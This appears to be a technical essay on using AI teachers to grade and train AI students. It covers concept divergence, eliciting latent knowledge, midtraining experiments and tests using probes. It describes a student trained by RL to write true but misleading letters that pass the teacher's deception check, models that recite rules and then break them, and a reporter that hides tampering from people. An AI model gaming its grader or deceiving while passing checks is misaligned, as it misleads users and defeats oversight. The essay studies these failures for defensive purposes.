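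An outside check should decide whether a change counts as progress. In Yang and colleagues' RL method, an answer key determines whether a response's tokens become more or less likely, and the self-teacher adjusts only the size of each token's update. For example, tokens in a wrong answer get a larger penalty if the self-teacher also gives them a low probability. On five tests of reasoning about images, the student averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for RL alone and 52.5% for ordinary self-distillation.

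With the researchers' settings, the teacher changed a token's update by at most 10% and had no effect after the first 50 of 200 steps. The later stability therefore came from RL with a reliable answer key. A gain of more than two points is surprising for such a small adjustment, and other teams need to repeat the result.

For conduct, people's judgements take the place of the answer key. Using the teacher's own grades as the reward in Guo and colleagues' conditions would defeat the conditions' purpose, because a teacher that has become lenient gives higher grades and so triggers its own replacement by a worse student. The student should become the teacher only after people's ratings of a random sample have risen.

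The team also needs checkpoints that include the student, the teacher, the teacher's prompt and memory, and the data and settings for that round. If the team restored only the student, a faulty teacher would cause the same failure again. The team may also have to go back further than it expects. In the chemistry run, the harmful copy came 39 steps before accuracy reached zero, so a team that kept only the last 30 steps would have had no sound teacher to restore.

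It helps to decide before training starts which results would make the developers go back to the earlier models, because nobody has a promising result to defend yet. For instance, they might restore the last approved teacher and student if the teacher's agreement with people on the fixed set falls by 5 points, or if people prefer the previous student's letters in a blind comparison. They can then repeat the round with the old teacher to find out whether the update caused the problem.

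The fixed set also needs some maintenance. As the student improves, the old letters become less like what it would write, so the developers should add new ones each round and report results on the old and new parts separately. If the written standard changes, people have to relabel the affected cases. They should also add borderline cases, which are the most likely to reveal concept divergence.

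## When teacher and student hold different concepts

Teacher and student can give the same definition of deception and still disagree about a letter, so developers have to measure concept divergence by how the two models sort cases. If $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the teacher's and the student's verdicts on letter $x$, their divergence over a collection of letters $P$ is the share on which they disagree:

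$$d(P) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[T(x) \neq S(x)\big]$$

The result depends on $P$. Training changes what the student writes, so the divergence can grow even if neither model changes how it sorts any particular letter.

### How 2% can become most of the output

Suppose the teacher counts a letter as deceptive only if it contains a false statement. The student also counts letters that mislead the buyer with true statements, such as "The cellar has been dry all summer". Of 10,000 training letters, 1,000 contain a false statement, 200 are true but misleading, and 8,800 are neither. The two models disagree only on the 200 misleading letters, so they agree on 98% of the total.

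It is hard to tell from these data which concept the student has learned. If 5% of the teacher's labels are simple mistakes, 500 labels are wrong, which is more than the 200 letters on which the two concepts differ. A random check of 50 letters has a 36% chance of including none of those 200.

RL can then make the disputed letters common. Suppose sellers like letters that hide the flooding, and the reward combines their satisfaction with the teacher's verdict on deception. A misleading but true letter earns 1, an open letter earns 0.5 and a false one earns 0. When RL includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best policy is

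$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The table applies this formula to the invented figures.

| | False | True but misleading | Open | Passes the teacher | Passes the student's concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| $\beta$ = 0.2 | 0.7% | 22% | 78% | 99% | 78% |
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 77% | 23% | almost 100% | 23% |

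The teacher now grades almost all the letters as honest, but most buyers are misled. The student may be able to tell misleading letters from open ones throughout training, but the reward does not discourage it from writing them. If both kinds of letter earned the same reward, the ratio of misleading to open letters would stay at 2 to 88. A small divergence is therefore most dangerous when the reward favours the disputed cases.

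### Three causes

Teacher and student may both have the relevant distinctions but interpret the written standard differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's model specification and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the responses, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the verdicts. The responses answered requests designed to set two values against each other, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

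One disagreement closely resembles the cellar letter. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the specification's factual accuracy requirement.

Even a single model may not interpret a concept consistently. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models give different verdicts when they apply a whole set of rules than when they apply each rule separately. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a grader must choose one meaning of an ambiguous term to give a verdict, so the developers may never notice that the term was ambiguous.

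**A distinction the teacher lacks.** A teacher may be unable to predict what a buyer will infer from a letter that never mentions spring. Telling such a teacher that "deceptive" includes false impressions will not help much, because it can't recognise them. This problem becomes more likely as the student becomes more capable than its teacher.

**Knowledge that does not guide behaviour.** The student may be able to predict the teacher's verdict on every letter and still write letters that the teacher would fail. Explaining the word further will not fix this, because the student already sorts the cases correctly.

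Developers can tell these causes apart by giving both models an explicit definition with a few examples, then having them sort new letters. If the models now agree, they had probably interpreted the concept differently. If the teacher still does little better than chance on misleading letters, it probably can't make the distinction. If the student sorts the letters as the teacher does but doesn't apply the same distinction when it writes, the problem is in the student's behaviour.

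### Translating between world models

The theory of missing distinctions comes mainly from work on how people could question an AI that understands more than they do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

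The AI and the people may describe the same room in different terms. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the AI tracks what is at each point in space. Christiano and his co-authors use the term ontology identification for the problem of finding how the AI's terms correspond to the person's. They describe two reporters that would give the same answers throughout training:

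$$\text{direct translator: } A\big(c(z)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } A\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $z$ is what the AI has worked out about the room, and $c$ converts it into the person's terms. The observations are $x$, and $h(x)$ is what a person would conclude from them. $A$ turns either result into an answer. If a thief has tampered with the camera too skilfully for a person to notice, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

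The same problem can arise when a model replaces the person as teacher. Suppose a letter says that a surveyor found the cellar sound, but a technical report attached to the request, which only the student can follow, shows that he didn't. A student that has learned to translate will call the letter's statement false, while one that has learned to predict the teacher's verdict will call it true. Any mistakes in the teacher's labels favour prediction, because copying them improves the student's training score.

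Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would rule out the simulator. Penalising complexity could work while the AI's own model is small, because the simulator needs a whole model of a person and the translator needs only the conversion. But the conversion gets longer as the AI's model grows, and it could eventually become more complex than the model of a person. Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, although the translator can reuse work the AI has already done.

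They also suggest comparing answers to nearly identical inputs. Developers could do this with pairs of letters that contain the same false statement, one with evidence the teacher can follow and one with evidence only the student can. If the student calls the statement false only in the first letter of each pair, it is probably predicting the teacher's answer.

These worst-case arguments show that training on good data can fail to produce a translator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues thought a clean mismatch, such as one side thinking in atoms and the other in solid objects, was unlikely in practice. They worried more about messy internal concepts that people might not recognise as concepts at all. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

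### Whether capable models converge on the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if capable learners tended to develop the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that they do, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a sceptical post, describes it as the claim that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many kinds of mind will arrive at them.

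The best theoretical case is a set of theorems by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. The theorems concern two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but may explain it with different hidden variables. They give conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of the other's, so that translation is possible. Roughly, the variable has to account for everything that separate parts of the evidence have in common, and each part has to be enough to reveal it. For example, several neighbours might independently describe a house, and their accounts might share only the fact that the cellar floods. If any one account is enough to establish the flooding, an agent that predicts the accounts well must represent it somehow. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met, but nobody has shown that the concept "honest"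 meets the conditions.

Measurements of real networks give mixed support. In 2024 Huh and collaborators proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

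Part of the dispute is about how to measure similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that raw scores can rise just because models are larger or because researchers compare many layers. After correcting for this, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but the trend in overall similarity mostly disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the correction itself can remove such a trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the resemblance comes from shared architecture.

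Even if two models firmly agreed about neighbours, they could still disagree about whether the cellar letter is deceptive. Both could place "dry all summer" close to "dry since June" but differ on what counts as "deceptive".

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against convergence in a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He would not be surprised to find an AI with a recognisable concept of electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", because an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He also puts human values in this group. One reply in the discussion is that a model has to represent people's values to predict what they do. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's general view a probability of about 10% to 20%.

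A teacher and student that both learned from human writing will probably converge on some concepts more than others. Both have had a lot of practice predicting facts about people, such as what a buyer will believe after reading a letter. The case for convergence is much weaker for concepts that depend on a model's own workings, such as whether it sincerely holds the opinion it has just stated.

### An expert teacher who sees the cases differently

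Some teaching experiments have measured how much a mismatch between teacher and student harms learning. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), teacher and student each had a grid of the same items, arranged differently. The teacher had a class label for every item and revealed one labelled example from each class. The simulated students then gave every other item the label of the nearest example on their own grid. The researchers could vary how many of the teacher's labels were wrong and how closely the two grids matched.

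A similar thing could happen with letters to a buyer. Suppose a teacher labels "The cellar never floods" deceptive and "The cellar floods most springs" honest. Both labels are correct, but a student could learn from them to judge letters either by literal truth or by what the buyer will believe. If it judges by literal truth, it will classify "dry all summer" as honest, even though the phrase is misleading. If it judges by what the buyer will believe, it will classify the phrase as deceptive.

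The researchers also tested 480 people as students of machine teachers. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same student accuracy as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, because many people did not choose the label of the nearest example. In simulations where one teacher adapted its examples to a whole group of students, average accuracy fell quickly as the group grew, because the students' grids differed.

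This is further evidence that accuracy alone does not make a good teacher, but the lessons were very simple. Each consisted of a single round of examples, and the simulated students could not change their grids. A language model can revise its representations over thousands of examples, so the same trade-off between errors and alignment would not carry over to it.

### The same fine-tuning with different results

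The documents a student was trained on earlier can also affect which concept it learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

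The chats fitted both explanations, just as the 98% of letters fit both concepts of deception. The documents seemed to determine which explanation the model learned. The method also lowered misbehaviour in tests of agentic misalignment from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. In the first Qwen model, the share of responses that reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm fell from 20% to 2% when the specification explained its rules, and to 12% when it gave more detailed rules.

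A later replication found a weaker effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. Documents that praise American things could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese chats, so they calculated the extra effect of combining the two:

$$I = V_{\text{both}} - V_{\text{chats}} - V_{\text{documents}} + V_{\text{neither}}$$

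Each $V$ measures how strongly a model shows the value after that training. Of 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. This was an approximate reproduction with one run per condition, but it suggests that developers cannot rely on documents to resolve an ambiguity in their chats.

In their main experiments, Baines and colleagues used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and gave others documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

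The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite approach. The charter models' rate fell from 90% to 13%, although they had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. The profit models' rate fell from 92% to 46%. A few cases on which two concepts disagree can therefore outweigh a large amount of general training text. This makes the teacher's labels on the 200 misleading cellar letters especially important. Wrong labels could teach the student the narrow concept, while a similar number of correct ones might teach it the broad one.

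Documents were also a weak substitute for examples of a rule. Two of the charter's seven rules never affected which choice was correct in fine-tuning. Documents about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

### Knowing the concept without acting on it

The charter models that switched to the cheapest crew could still recite the charter, and their stated preference was still to follow rules rather than make a profit. In ordinary conversation, they were hard to distinguish from the models that followed the charter. A team that tested its student only by asking about the written standard would have missed the problem.

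Something similar happened when the researchers used RL instead of SFT for the ambiguous examples. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

In a related gap, Anthropic's models answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?" after training on documents about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gap remained when the training included good, constitution-aligned answers, and that even Claude Opus 4.5 had it.

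A model could answer the question about Claude from its knowledge of the documents, as it might answer a question about a character in a novel. However, the gap between that answer and its answer to the question about "you" does not prove that hidden values guide its actions, because the word "you" may bring out a different style of answer and both questions test only what the model says. Developers can compare both answers with the model's behaviour on a task where the constitution's view and the likely alternative lead to different actions.

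### Tests and what they miss

**Disputed edge cases.** Developers can write letters that vary truth and misleadingness separately, then have both models sort them.

| | Buyer gets the right idea | Buyer gets the wrong idea |
|---|---|---|
| All statements true | "It floods most springs." | "It has been dry all summer." |
| A statement is false | "It turns into a lake every April." | "It has never flooded." |

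The exaggeration about the lake shows whether a model rejects all literal falsehoods or only misleading ones. Developers can find cases they would not have thought of by generating many requests that set two values against each other and keeping those on which several models disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' study, requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed were 4.6 times as likely as random ones to make every model violate the specification, often because its principles conflicted or were ambiguous. This method misses errors that all the models share. Sorting tests miss a student that classifies letters correctly but writes misleading ones, so the developers should have the student write letters for the same situations.

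**Explanations of verdicts.** A model's reason for its verdict can show that it was checking for false statements and never considered the buyer. But the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, as the charter models' statements illustrate. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* trained a new word to stand for a concept, had the model describe the word in English, and checked whether putting the description back into the model produced the same behaviour. Developers can do something similar by giving a model's definition of "deceptive" to a fresh copy and comparing the two copies' verdicts. They should use disputed letters, since either definition would reproduce 98% of the verdicts on ordinary ones.

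An **internal probe** is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It might show that a student represents a letter as misleading even when the student's verdict is "honest". But many probes have a narrower target. Those in *Telling FIBS* (2026) detect statements that the model believes to be false, so they would not be expected to flag "dry all summer". *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe caught 57% of its target cases, and the combined probes caught 36% of all three kinds. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the falsification probe caught 19%.

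Probes can also raise false alarms. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a model told to protect Boeing's reputation answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. A general deception probe flagged the answer, but a probe trained on outright lies did not.

The original problem returns when the developers choose training examples for a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if a model always answers truthfully in those examples, a probe for the truth fits them as well as a probe for the answer the model is supposed to give. Similarly, a probe trained on the teacher's labels could be detecting either false statements or false impressions, so the developers need to include true but misleading letters labeled by people.

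People have to decide which concept the developers intended, but they disagree too. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two reviewers who checked software designs against written criteria agreed on 89.6% of 852 judgements. If people disagree about a tenth of cases, their labels on a random sample will not show whether a 2% difference between models is real. It is better to have several people discuss the disputed letters, record their reasons, and be allowed to answer "undecided".

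Adding their rulings to the written standard can help, but the choice of examples matters. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models judge which regulatory requirements an automatic checker could verify. Boundary rules and worked examples reduced the share of contested verdicts by 31 points for the EU's AI Act and by 20 points for rules from FINRA, an American financial regulator. When the researchers swapped the eight examples for eight equally correct ones, accuracy on the verdicts that were no longer contested changed from 58% to 76%. Developers should therefore test more than one set of examples on letters that were not used to write the rulings. People can also miss a distinction that only the student has, for example when only the student can recognise from a technical report that a claim is false. To rule on those letters, they need an expert or a physical check of the cellar.
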